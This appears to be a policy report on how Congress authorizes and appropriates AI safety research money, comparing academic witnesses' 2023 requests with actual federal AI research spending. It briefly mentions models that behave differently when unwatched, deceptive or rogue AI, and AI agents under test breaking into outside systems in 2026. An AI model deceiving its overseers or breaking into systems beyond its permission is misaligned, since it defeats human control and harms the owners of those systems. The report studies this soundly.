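# Congressional Funding for AI Safety Research: What Academic Witnesses Asked For and What Congress Provided

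## How Congress authorizes and funds research

Since 2023, university scientists have asked Congress for major public investment in research on making artificial intelligence safe and keeping it under human control. The best known are Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who both testified at a Senate hearing in July 2023. This report examines how much money Congress then provided.

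A witness's proposal goes through many stages before a research group receives money. After the hearing, an authorizing bill needs a committee vote and passage by both chambers. The President then submits a budget request, Congress writes an appropriations bill and its explanatory statement, and the agency prepares a spending plan, runs a grant competition and makes an award. Different people decide at each stage, and a proposal can stop at any of them.

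The two agencies that matter most are the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NSF funds basic research and teaching in engineering and the nonmedical sciences, mostly through grants to universities. It is the main federal funder of university computer science, and Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026) lists computer science among the fields that depend on it most. NIST is a Commerce Department agency whose mission includes "advancing measurement science, standards, and technology", according to a House Science Committee hearing charter (2026). It houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government.

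### What counts as AI safety research

Any funding total depends on how AI safety research is defined. In the narrow sense, it means alignment and control research, which is work on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. The broader federal category, trustworthy-AI research, also includes reliability, fairness, privacy, security and explainability.

A grant to test whether a language model still follows its instructions when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching funds alignment and control research. A grant to make a skin-cancer classifier as accurate on dark skin as on light skin funds trustworthy-AI research, but not work on controlling AI. If NSF gave $1 million to the first project and $4 million to the second, federal spending on AI safety research could correctly be reported as $1 million under the narrow definition or $5 million under the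 broad one. Some projects could fit either category. A method for explaining a neural network's answers might help a bank justify a loan decision or help a laboratory catch a deceptive model, so whoever counts the spending has to decide how to classify it.

### From a hearing to an authorizing law

A committee chair decides whether to hold a hearing, and the chair and the senior member of the other party decide whom to invite. A witness's request has no legal force. It remains only part of the hearing record unless a member of Congress puts it into a bill.

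A committee's power to support research also depends on its jurisdiction. The judiciary committees deal with courts, criminal law, civil liberties and antitrust, so they can write rules on who is liable for an AI system's harms, but they do not write NSF's programs or its budget. The House Science Committee and, for the most part, the Senate Commerce Committee write the laws that govern NSF and NIST. These committees can create a grant program and say how large it should be, but the power to fund it belongs to the Appropriations Committees, which have jurisdiction over measures that provide money, cancel earlier appropriations or transfer unspent balances (Saturno and Lynch, 2023, *The Appropriations Process*). The July 2023 hearing took place before a Judiciary subcommittee, which could not fund research itself. Senators usually sit on several committees, however, so a persuaded senator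 could take the idea to another one.

Any member may introduce an authorizing bill, which then goes to the committee with jurisdiction over its subject. The chair decides whether the committee votes on it, and most bills get no further. If the committee approves the bill, party leaders decide whether it gets time on the floor. The House can pass it by a simple majority. In the Senate, a single objection can force supporters to find 60 votes to end debate. Both chambers must pass the same text, and the President must sign it or Congress must override his veto. A bill that has not become law when a two-year Congress ends must be reintroduced. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

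### Authorization against appropriation

The law that comes out of all this is an authorization. It creates a program or sets a ceiling on its spending, and it provides no money. An appropriation is a separate law, normally passed for one fiscal year, that lets an agency spend a stated sum. (The federal fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30 and takes its name from the year in which it ends, so fiscal year 2027, or FY2027, began in October 2026.)

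Suppose Congress passes a law that creates an AI control grant program at NSF and authorizes $100 million for it in FY2027. The program has no money when the President signs the law, so a headline saying that Congress "approved $100 million" for it would be wrong. If the appropriations act then provides $15 million, NSF can award only $15 million. Congress may also provide nothing. According to Saturno (2023), in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, this is true even if the authorizing law calls for "not less than" a certain sum. The $100 million records what the science committee thought the program needed, and under House and Senate rules it is a ceiling that members can enforce by raising an objection on the floor.

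Authorizing bills often say that an agency shall do something "subject to the availability of appropriations". The phrase makes the duty conditional, so the NSF director must run the grant program if Congress funds it but can lawfully leave it unopened otherwise. Without the phrase, the duty would be unconditional, but the agency would still have no lawful way to pay for the program without an appropriation. Saturno explains that an agency without an appropriation it can use for a program has no general power to take money that Congress provided for other purposes.

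Congress can fund a program that no specific law has authorized, or one whose authorization has expired. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Budget Process* uses the term "unauthorized appropriations" for money that continues a program after its authorization has expired. A House member can object to such an item, but the House often waives the objection, and once the appropriation becomes law it serves as its own authorization. NSF also already has broad authority to support science, so it could fund alignment and control research from its general research account without a new law. The government could therefore have spent money on AI safety even without a law specifically authorizing it.

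### The budget request and the appropriations bill

The annual budget cycle begins whether or not Congress has passed an authorizing bill. By law the President must send Congress a budget request by the first Monday in February, though it often comes late, and each agency then submits a detailed justification. An idea left out of the request lacks White House support, but Congress can still fund it, and Congress can also reject what the White House proposes. For FY2026 the administration proposed cutting NSF by 57 percent, and Congress rejected the cut, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Conference Bill Summary*. Congress may also reject a proposed cut to NASA for FY2027. *House Republicans Propose Cutting Science Budgets, but by Less than Trump* (McKenzie, 2026) reported that the administration requested $18.8 billion for NASA, while the House bill would provide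 $24.4 billion.

Each chamber's Appropriations Committee has 12 subcommittees, each of which writes one yearly bill. The Commerce, Justice, Science (CJS) bill funds both NSF and NIST. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025) also lists NASA, the FBI, the federal prisons and the Census Bureau under that bill. The full committee gives each subcommittee a spending ceiling, so an extra dollar for AI safety grants has to come from something else in the bill. The subcommittee chair usually writes the first draft. Members outside the committee can request money for a program or a sentence of instruction to an agency, but the chair can leave either out. The bill then has to pass the subcommittee, the full committee and both chambers, and it may again need 60 votes in the Senate.

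### How far an explanatory statement binds

An appropriations act contains little detail about research. Congress funds NSF through six accounts, one of which covers nearly all its research grants. Setting education funding aside, neither chamber's committee bill for FY2026 divided that account among the sciences. The detail is in the explanatory statement, which the Appropriations Committees negotiate to accompany the final bill and which specifies how much should go to particular programs. Each committee also writes its own report earlier in the process.

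An explanatory statement does not bind an agency on its own, because Congress does not vote on it and the President does not sign it. The Congressional Research Service's *Regular Appropriations Acts* gives an example from 2013, when Congress appropriated $500,000 for a review of how the FBI had carried out the 9/11 Commission's recommendations. The explanatory statement directed the FBI to report the findings, including any new evidence about the attacks. Private plaintiffs later sued over evidence they said the report had ignored, but they lost because the act funded a review and did not require a report.

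The figures in the statement are binding, however, if the act itself refers to them and directs the agency to follow them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, examined seven such provisions in a 2008 appropriations act and concluded that all seven bound the agency to the sums in the statement. Even without such a provision, agencies seldom defy the committees that will write next year's budget. *Appropriations Report Language* (Aherne, 2023) likewise describes this text as influencing how agencies use their funds, though it lacks the force of a statute.

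The verb in a recommendation also affects how easily an official can check whether the agency followed it. According to the Council of Graduate Schools' *House Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025), the House committee "provides" $25 million in its FY2026 recommendations for the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a shared computing service for researchers. It only "encourages" NSF to support research on AI's implications for society. An official can check whether the agency spent $25 million on the pilot, but the encouragement has no sum attached, and NSF could satisfy it with a study of AI and employment that is unrelated to safety under either definition.

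### What a continuing resolution does to a new program

Congress rarely finishes its appropriations bills by October 1. When it misses that date, it passes a continuing resolution, a temporary law that keeps agencies funded, usually near the previous year's level. Congress passed no regular CJS bill for FY2025, and a continuing resolution covered the whole year. The FY2026 act, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119–74* (2026), is dated January 23, 2026, nearly four months into the year it funds.

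FY2027 appropriations are also late. Smith (2026) reported in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* that the House cleared the current continuing resolution by 370 votes to 48 on September 1, 2026, when none of the 12 regular bills had passed Congress. The President signed it the next day, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. It expires on December 11. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, called another continuing resolution the most likely outcome and quoted Senator Mike Rounds of the Appropriations Committee as expecting one to last until February or March.

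The resolution mostly means that existing grant programs start the year without growth, but it can keep new ones from starting at all. Section 104 of the resolution, which the Congressional Record (2026) prints in full, bars agencies from using its general funding to begin or resume any project or activity that had no funds in FY2026. For programs that normally pay out much of their money at the start of the year, Section 109 forbids early grant awards that would limit Congress's final choices. Section 110 requires agencies to take "only the most limited funding action" the law permits. If Congress had created the hypothetical $100 million program in the summer of 2026, the program would have no funding now.

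Congress can write exceptions, which budget staff call anomalies, into a continuing resolution. The current resolution has one that lets the Treasury Department prepare to host a G7 financial summit despite the ban on new activities. An AI safety program could get an exception too, but someone in the negotiations would have to ask for it.

### From the agency to the grant

After an appropriation becomes law, the agency draws up a spending plan, overseen by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Agencies may not spend more than Congress provided or use the money for another purpose, and with limited exceptions they may not refuse to spend it. For example, according to the Congressional Research Service, Congress included $234 million for NSF's major research facilities in the FY2025 law as emergency funding, but the President canceled it because he said the need was not an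 emergency.

Agency leaders have wide discretion within a large research account. They decide how much goes to computer science, and program staff then decide which topics to invite in a call for proposals. A topic can go unfunded at this stage without anyone voting against it. For example, a call for "trustworthy AI" may bring in fifty proposals on fairness and two on control, and most of the money will then tend to go to fairness.

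At NSF, outside experts usually review the applications. A program officer then recommends which to fund, a division director has to agree, and the grants office makes the award. *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report*, from COSSA, an association of social science organizations, describes rules in force since December 15, 2025 that cut the minimum number of outside reviews from three to two and make review panels optional. The University of Utah's *Changes to NSF Peer Review Process* says the purpose is to issue FY2026 awards faster.

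On May 29, 2026, OMB proposed a rule that would require senior appointees to check grants against the President's priorities before agencies issue them. The American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of June 1, 2026* (2026) traces the proposal to an August 2025 executive order that gave political appointees the final say. The rule would also let an agency end a grant whenever it judges that doing so is in its own interest. The administration has already terminated billions of dollars' worth of awards, often because it thought they did not fit its policies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). Congress used the current continuing resolution to block OMB from putting the rule into effect, but only through December 11.

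## What academic witnesses asked Congress to fund

The witnesses at the July 2023 hearing were Bengio, Russell and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, said he wanted to use the hearing to "write real laws". According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the session lasted two and a quarter hours. Much of that time went to election disinformation, Google's stake in Anthropic, chip factories in Taiwan and the pay of contractors in Kenya, and only a few minutes went to research money.

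Both professors spent most of their testimony on regulation, including licenses for developers, outside audits and a new federal agency. Their funding requests fill only a few paragraphs, and neither professor named a dollar amount.

### Bengio's parity principle

Bengio made the largest request. In his opening statement, he called for spending "at least as much" on safety as the world was investing in AI capabilities. Near the end of the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked each witness for one or two things Congress should do right away. Russell chose a regulatory agency and a rule that would take dangerous systems off the market, and Amodei chose testing and auditing. Bengio endorsed Russell's choices and again asked for investment in safety equal to spending on capabilities.

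His wording does not specify how much of this Congress would pay. The benchmark is global investment, most of it private. He also told Hawley that the money could come through "incentives to companies" or direct investment in nonprofit organizations. A tax credit for a company's safety research or a grant from the Canadian government would therefore count toward parity.

Bengio stated the parity principle only in his spoken remarks. *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) instead called for major investments "on par with past efforts such as the space program or nuclear technologies". He gave no dollar figure for either comparison.

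He wanted the money to fund open research on AI safety and governance, which would give regulators and developers better safety methods. He also wanted it to fund research on countermeasures against rogue AI, meaning systems that act against people's interests, either by design or because their developers lost control of them. He told the senators that regulation alone would not be enough because some people would ignore the rules, though he estimated that good rules might cut the chance of a rogue AI by a factor of 100.

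The countermeasures work would take place in a network of highly secure laboratories in several countries. Bengio gave several reasons for this design:

- Nobody yet knows how to solve the problem, so laboratories with independent research programs should try different approaches.
- The laboratories should be nonprofit, because the aim of making money could conflict with the aim of protecting the public.
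- If one member country stopped being a democracy, the others would still have the knowledge and the staff to defend themselves.
- Oversight by several governments would reduce the risk of an arms race.

He suggested starting with the G7 or with the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

A week later, in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) asked a federal advisory committee for "massive investments". Open research would go to academic laboratories through faster and larger grants. Governments would pay most of the cost of the secure laboratories, which would work much like academic ones but share classified results only within the network. They would also need enough money to pool expensive computing and attract talented staff.

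NSF could fund the academic half of this request through its existing grants. The secure network is a poor fit for NSF, which mainly supports open research at universities. Congress would probably have had to create a new program for it, and perhaps a new institution.

### Russell's request to NSF and an international body

Russell asked for less, but part of his request was easier to act on. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) wrote that NSF's new program on safe learning-enabled systems was small and that "far more is needed". He noted that foundations and private individuals were paying for most AI safety research, including part of the NSF program. Since the program already existed, Congress could have met this part of his request by giving NSF more money for it, though Russell did not say how much more.

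He also discussed an international research organization comparable to CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund jointly. He attributed the idea to "some observers" and said such a body could coordinate and fund research, spread the results and work with regulators, without needing a central laboratory. That wording makes it a weaker request than the one about NSF.

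Russell reasoned that progress on AI safety benefits all states, which suggests wide membership and open results, but Bengio wanted his network to be a coalition of democracies that would keep some findings secret. A single American appropriation could not easily fund both plans.

Russell listed four research directions, all aimed at AI systems that are safe by design:

- Systems that learn what people want. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favors the answers they prefer. They also include assistance games, a mathematical framework for machines that help people while learning what those people prefer.
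- Formal oracles, which are systems that can reason only by provably sound steps and so cannot deceive or give wrong answers.
- "Well-founded" AI, built from components with precise meanings, so that engineers can work out how the whole system will behave from its parts.
- Formal methods, an established branch of computer science that proves programs correct. Russell wrote that it had little overlap with AI research and that the overlap would have to grow considerably before anyone could guarantee an AI system's safety.

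All four directions fall under alignment and control research. The last three depend heavily on mathematical proof, which matches his remark at the hearing that he prefers guarantees to best efforts. The list covers less of the research on testing existing language models for dangerous behavior or monitoring them in use, so a grant program that followed it closely would have left out much of the work that Amodei wanted the government to fund.

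Russell did not mention research money in his spoken opening statement. When Blumenthal asked about countermeasures, he agreed that a new AI agency should be able to fund and coordinate research on them, but he doubted that any agency could match private spending. He had more confidence in mandatory recalls. He argued that if a company had to withdraw a system that broke a safety rule, it would have a strong incentive to pay for research on controlling its systems.

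Blumenthal was receptive, saying that the government "has an obligation to invest" in safety. He wanted the proposed new regulator, which did not exist at the time, to pay for some of the research.

### The December 2023 forum

Bengio and Russell each submitted a statement to the Senate again on December 6, 2023, for a forum on "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". It was one of the AI Insight Forums that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and a bipartisan group of senators organized that fall, separately from committee hearings.

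Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, primarily recommended regulation requiring developers of potentially catastrophic systems to show that the systems were safe before fully training or deploying them. His second recommendation was to advance alignment research and build aligned AI systems that could help defend against dangerous ones. He proposed that several government-funded, nonprofit frontier AI laboratories, spread across liberal democracies, do this work and share information.

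The proposal had grown since July, when the laboratories were to study countermeasures. Bengio's reasoning now assumed that they would have frontier systems, the most capable AI. If one AI went out of control or fell into the wrong hands, he wrote, the others could still help defend democracy. Developing such systems would cost far more than running a research group that studies other people's models. At the July hearing he had put the cost of training a large model at about $100 million. If five laboratories each trained one such model a year, they would spend $500 million a year before salaries and security.

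Bengio recognized that the plan also carried a risk, because government-funded frontier laboratories would add developers to a field he thought was already moving too fast. He warned against starting an AI race before researchers had made progress on control. As a safeguard, he suggested that each laboratory might answer to both the regulator and a board that included independent academics, civil society groups and representatives of other countries.

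In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) focused on the principle that developers should have to prove to regulators that their systems are safe before releasing them, as makers of medicines and aircraft do. On research, he called for a coordinated international effort and referred senators to his July list, but did not repeat his request for more NSF funding.

### What parity would cost

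In his July testimony, Russell cited a report by the investor Ian Hogarth that eight organizations had raised $20 billion in the first three months of 2023 to develop artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every relevant respect. At that rate, they would raise $80 billion in a year. Under Bengio's parity principle, the world would then have to spend at least that much on safety each year.

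Russell added that $20 billion was approximately ten times NSF's entire budget for the same period. Congress provided NSF about $9.9 billion for FY2023, or roughly $2.5 billion a quarter, so the multiple was about eight.

His spoken version was less precise. He told the subcommittee that roughly $10 billion a month was going into such startups, "about 10 times" the amount of the entire NSF. That is about 12 times NSF's monthly budget but about equal to its yearly budget, which a senator could easily have thought he meant. The monthly figure is also inconsistent with $20 billion a quarter, which is less than $7 billion a month. At $10 billion a month, parity would cost $120 billion a year.

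Even the $80 billion estimate is rough. Companies often raise money in one quarter and spend it over several years, so a single large deal can inflate the annual rate. But fundraising figures leave out what companies such as Google spend on AI from their own revenue.

Still, the estimate shows how large the request was. It is about eight times what NSF received for all the sciences in FY2023, and two and a half times the $32 billion a year that a bipartisan group of senators recommended in 2024 for all nondefense AI research. It is also more than three times the $24.4 billion that the House bill would give NASA for FY2027, so Bengio's two benchmarks were far apart, at least if today's NASA is a fair stand-in for the space program.

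Companies, foundations and other governments could pay part of the $80 billion. Even if they covered 90 percent, Congress would have to provide $8 billion a year, which would nearly double NSF's budget if the money went there.

Investment has since grown much larger. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) reported 2026 capital spending plans of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. The total is as much as $740 billion, or about 85 times NSF's FY2026 budget of roughly $8.75 billion. Some of that money pays for warehouses and for data centers that run existing products, rather than for new capabilities. The total also leaves out salaries and every other AI company. If only half of it counted as spending on new capabilities, parity would require $370 billion a year, and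 a 10 percent share for Congress would be $37 billion.

Bengio's parity target also rises with the spending it is meant to match, so a safety budget that met the target in 2023 would cover only a fraction of it in 2026. If he had asked for a fixed sum, such as $1 billion a year, Congress could have met the request with the same appropriation each year.

### Other academics

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, asked for safety research money before Bengio and Russell did. He testified alongside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on May 16, 2023 (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, 2023). When a senator asked what reforms he would make, Marcus listed a safety review before wide deployment, an agency to monitor AI, and money for AI safety research. He said the research should have both a short-term and a long-term part (*Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing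 on AI*).

Marcus (2023) made a narrower request in his follow-up answers, *Replies to Senate Queries*. He asked the government to fund AI that could reason about human values, which he considered a long way off. He thought generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, was a poor foundation for it, so much of the money would have gone to alternatives to today's models and relatively little to making those models safer. He did not name a sum or an agency to make the grants.

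Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He made five recommendations to the October 24 Insight Forum on innovation in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (Tegmark, 2023). The first four dealt with licensing, cybersecurity, a federal authority and legal liability. In the fifth, he asked for more federal money for technical AI safety, better ways to measure risks, and countermeasures against misuse and unforeseen behavior. He too named neither an amount nor an agency.

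Fei-Fei Li of Stanford told the Senate Homeland Security Committee on September 14, 2023, that the country needed a "moonshot" in public AI investment (Li 2023, *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement*). She wanted it to include national laboratories and the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), the shared computing service for researchers. Her main concern was that universities could no longer afford frontier research. She said academia had produced three of the 32 significant AI breakthroughs in 2022, and government laboratories none. Faculty at her institute, Stanford HAI, had also complained that Britain's proposed public research cloud was five times the size of the American one.

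Li named a bill, the CREATE AI Act, which would make NAIRR permanent. Members had already introduced it in both chambers, so her request was further along than the others, even without a dollar figure. But her request was for AI research in general. A scientist could use NAIRR to study deceptive models or to build a better program for reading X-rays, and Li's own examples came mostly from health care. She also listed predictions that AI would end the world among the "wild claims" she hoped to demystify, so her testimony should not be counted as support for Bengio's program.

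### An industry comparison

Amodei (2023), an industry witness, made a more practical request than the two professors who testified beside him. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, he asked Congress to fund "both measurement and research on measurement". He argued that nobody could yet find all of a model's dangerous behaviors without releasing it widely, and that legally required safety tests would be "a rubber stamp" until that changed.

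He wanted NIST to oversee the work because measurement is its mission. He also proposed that NAIRR fund some of the research, so that the research would serve the public interest and not depend on a company. NIST already existed, and Congress was already considering NAIRR.

Amodei gave no sum at the hearing, but his company, Anthropic, had published one. Its *An AI policy tool for today* (April 2023) urged Congress to increase NIST's funding for AI measurement and standards. A longer Anthropic memo put the increase at $15 million above the FY2023 level, including $5 million that NIST had already requested. This is the only request covered here that named an agency, an amount and a baseline year, which is the form appropriators use. It was also tiny compared with $80 billion, which is more than 5,000 times as much. An AI company may benefit from government tests that its customers trust, just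 as professors may benefit from research grants.

Jack Clark, also of Anthropic, argued for NAIRR in testimony to the House Science Committee. He said that before 2020, developing a large AI system cost between $10,000 and $100,000, which a university could raise through ordinary grants. Because costs had since risen so much, he urged Congress to invest "ambitiously" in shared computing.

Nonprofit researchers made similar requests. Malo Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. In *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) suggested that Congress fund tests of dangerous capabilities by giving NIST more money, reserving part of NAIRR or setting up a system of outside auditors. He also wanted research on how to verify whether a computer cluster is being used to develop AI, which a treaty limiting AI would need. He did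 not name a sum either.

### Requests in 2025 and 2026

Requests by university witnesses are harder to find after 2023. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders heard from a panel of AI researchers that included David Krueger, who said the field had not solved alignment. According to Citizen Portal's *Researchers on Sanders panel* (2026), the panelists urged funding and rules that would reward safety-focused development. That account is a machine-written summary and carries a disclaimer about possible errors. It gives no amount and does not identify which panelist asked for the money.

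In summer 2026, AI agents under test broke into outside computer systems. No university witness is known to have asked Congress for a specific sum in the months that followed. The 2023 statements remain the clearest record of what academics wanted Congress to fund.

| Who asked | When | What the money would support | Proposed institution | Sum named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Academics** | | | | |
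| Marcus | May and June 2023 | Safety research; AI that can reason about human values | None named | No |
| Bengio | July 2023 | Open safety research; countermeasures against rogue AI | Network of secure nonprofit laboratories in several countries | No; parity with global capabilities spending |
| Russell | July 2023 | AI that is safe by design | NSF; possibly an international body like CERN | No; "far more" than NSF's program |
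| Li | September 2023 | AI research in general | NAIRR, through the CREATE AI Act; national laboratories | No |
| Tegmark | October 2023 | Technical safety, risk measurement, countermeasures | None named | No |
| Bengio | December 2023 | Alignment research and defensive AI | Several government-funded nonprofit frontier laboratories | No |
| Russell | December 2023 | Coordinated international safety research | None named | No |
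| **Industry and nonprofit comparisons** | | | | |
| Anthropic | 2023 | AI measurement and standards | NIST | Yes; $15 million over FY2023 |
| Amodei | July 2023 | Measurement and research on measurement | NIST and NAIRR | No |
| Bourgon | December 2023 | Tests for dangerous capabilities; ways to verify how computers are used | NIST, NAIRR or outside auditors | No |
| Clark | February 2024 | Computing for researchers | NAIRR | No |

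## The $32 billion target for all AI research

None of the academic witnesses named a sum for safety research. The largest sum anyone put before the Senate was $32 billion a year, which was for all AI research. It comes from a March 2021 commission report, published more than two years before Bengio and Russell testified.

### The commission's recommendation

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, in 2018. *Accelerating AI Innovation*, a chapter of its final report, urged Congress to double non-defense AI research funding every year, from about $1 billion in FY2020 to $32 billion in FY2026. Doubling every year from FY2020 would have given $64 billion by FY2026. To reach $32 billion that year, the doubling has to start from $2 billion in FY2022, which gives $8 billion in FY2024 and $16 billion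 in FY2025.

The commissioners worried that professors and graduate students were leaving universities for industry, and that the country was training too few AI specialists. The American Institute of Physics reported that they separately asked for defense AI research funding to rise to $8 billion a year by 2025.

They listed 11 research areas that deserved priority because companies might neglect them. One was testing and evaluation, including better methods to "explore, predict, and control" the behavior of AI systems, which comes close to alignment and control research. Others were robustness against attack and ways to assess an AI system's risks. But the list also included systems that pursue goals with little human supervision and progress toward more general AI. An agency could have spent its whole increase making AI more capable and still followed the recommendation.

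The commissioners gave no amount for any of the 11 research areas, but they did for other proposals. They wanted $600 million for 30 more National AI Research Institutes, which are university research centers, and about $125 million a year for awards to leading scientists. They also proposed a National Technology Foundation, covering AI and seven other fields, with a budget of $20 billion a year by FY2026.

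### From the commission to the Senate roadmap

Yll Bajraktari was the commission's executive director. He and Schmidt later founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that promotes American competitiveness in technology. In fall 2023, Bajraktari brought the $32 billion figure to one of Schumer's AI Insight Forums.

*Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari* told the senators that Congress "must appropriate $32 billion" for non-defense AI research, starting with full funding for the science programs in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Bajraktari also asked for money for NAIRR, but not for safety research. He discussed AI's harms separately, under governance, where he recommended that existing regulators concentrate on the uses with the greatest consequences for society.

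Schumer and three colleagues, Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and Democrat Martin Heinrich, published their roadmap on May 15, 2024, and adopted the commission's figure as a goal to reach as soon as possible. The Washington Times (2024) quoted the roadmap's target of "at least $32 billion per year for (non-defense) AI innovation". Jalonick (2024), in *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI*, instead reported $32 billion over three years, which would be less than $11 billion a year. The roadmap's wording makes it an annual figure.

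The senators wrote "innovation" where the commission had written "research and development", and their spending list was correspondingly broad. They wanted the Appropriations Committee to close the gap with emergency appropriations, which do not count against the usual spending limits. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the list item by item in *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*. It included:

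- a research effort across the whole government, covering "AI-ready" data, responsible innovation, and trustworthy-AI topics such as transparency, explainability, privacy, interoperability and security
- the parts of the CHIPS and Science Act that Congress had not fully funded, and research on designing and making advanced AI chips
- the CREATE AI Act and an expansion of NAIRR
- "AI Grand Challenge" programs to reward ambitious research
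- AI testing at NIST, including the US AI Safety Institute, along with overdue work on NIST's buildings
- computer systems and staff for the bureau that enforces export controls
- research on robotics, manufacturing and critical infrastructure
- election security grants and better technology for government services

The first item on the list included safety research in the form of trustworthy-AI research. A separate item covered both the Safety Institute and building repairs. The five trustworthy-AI topics did not include alignment or control, although some explainability research contributes to that work.

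The senators assigned no amount to either item or to anything else on the list. Mowshowitz complained that they seemed to have taken the commission's total and written a list of things they wanted, without a budget. He liked many of the items and thought the safety provisions were good, but pointed out that semiconductors alone could use up most of the money.

A separate list of 12 national security items also touched on safety. It included tools for evaluating AI models at the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, and an assessment of how AI could worsen chemical, biological and nuclear threats. This list also had no dollar amounts.

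The senators mostly talked about competition when they presented the plan. According to Insurance Journal's *US Senators Unveil AI Policy Roadmap, Seek Government Funding Boost* (2024), Schumer called the sum "surge emergency funding to cement America's dominance in AI", and Rounds said China was probably spending about ten times as much as the United States on AI development. The roadmap was not a bill, and Congress never came close to appropriating the sum.

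### What the government spent

Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution reminded a Senate Commerce subcommittee of the target on March 3, 2026, well into the year in which spending was supposed to reach $32 billion. His *Written statement* (2026) put government investment in AI research at $2.98 billion in 2024 and $3.32 billion in 2025. He used the gap to argue for more research money, mainly to help businesses and regions adopt AI, but did not ask for safety research.

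Muro took his figures from the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD), which coordinates federal computing research and adds up what agencies spend on it. But NITRD lists the $3.32 billion as the amount the Biden administration requested for FY2025, not the amount the government spent. *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also treated about $3.3 billion as money invested that year.

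This figure is also not directly comparable with the target, which covers only non-defense research. NITRD describes its totals as non-defense, but the agencies it lists include several Defense Department offices. Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* shows $314 million for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and $233 million for the rest of the department in the core part of the FY2025 request. Without that money, the request falls to less than $2.8 billion.

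A newer NITRD report, the *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (May 2026), gives actual amounts for FY2024 and estimates for FY2025 based on the money Congress provided. Its two categories of AI research total $3.91 billion for FY2024 and $4.19 billion for FY2025. Both totals are well above Muro's figures, but they explicitly include defense. Without the Defense Department, the totals are $3.11 billion and $3.34 billion. The $3.3 billion figure for non-defense research in FY2025 was therefore about right, even though it came from a budget request that included defense.

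| Fiscal year | Commission's non-defense schedule | All reported AI research | Without the Defense Department | Share of the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $8 billion | $3.91 billion | $3.11 billion | 39% |
| 2025 | $16 billion | $4.19 billion (estimate) | $3.34 billion | 21% |
| 2026 | $32 billion | $2.82 billion (President's request) | $2.19 billion | 7% |

The FY2026 row shows only what the President requested. NITRD has not reported what agencies received, and Congress gave them much more than he requested. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* finds that Congress funded all five major research agencies it compares above the request. Their research funding ranged from 3 percent below FY2025 levels to 3 percent above. If AI kept the same share of their budgets, non-defense AI research would again have received about $3.3 billion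 in FY2026, roughly a tenth of the target.

### What the totals count and omit

NITRD's core category covers projects mainly about AI, such as work on general machine learning methods. Its crosscutting category covers the AI portion of projects mainly about something else, such as robots or large medical databases.

The National Institutes of Health is the largest funder in the count because of the crosscutting category. It reported $1.26 billion for FY2025, or 30 percent of the total, and more than three-quarters of that was crosscutting. The Agriculture Department reported another $111 million. A study that uses machine learning to find patterns in patient records can therefore count toward federal "AI research" even if it contributes nothing to AI safety.

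The count also leaves out most of the $772 million that the Energy Department estimated it would spend on high-capability computing infrastructure and applications in FY2025, because the department classified only $60 million of that as AI research. Spending by private companies is not included either.

These figures do not show how much money went to safety research. NITRD says that agencies fund research on the "interpretability, controllability, and steerability" of AI systems, which is part of alignment and control research. But NITRD counts this work under security and resilience, along with research on cyberattacks and stolen data, and does not report a separate amount for it. If agencies had moved $100 million from AI research on crops to research on AI control, the total would have stayed the same.

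### Energy Department research

The Energy Department's funding for AI research grew from about $408 million in FY2024 to $560 million in FY2025. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the nuclear arsenal, reported another $60 million in FY2024 and $86 million in FY2025. Because a continuing resolution covered all of FY2025, much of the increase was probably shifted from other research rather than newly appropriated.

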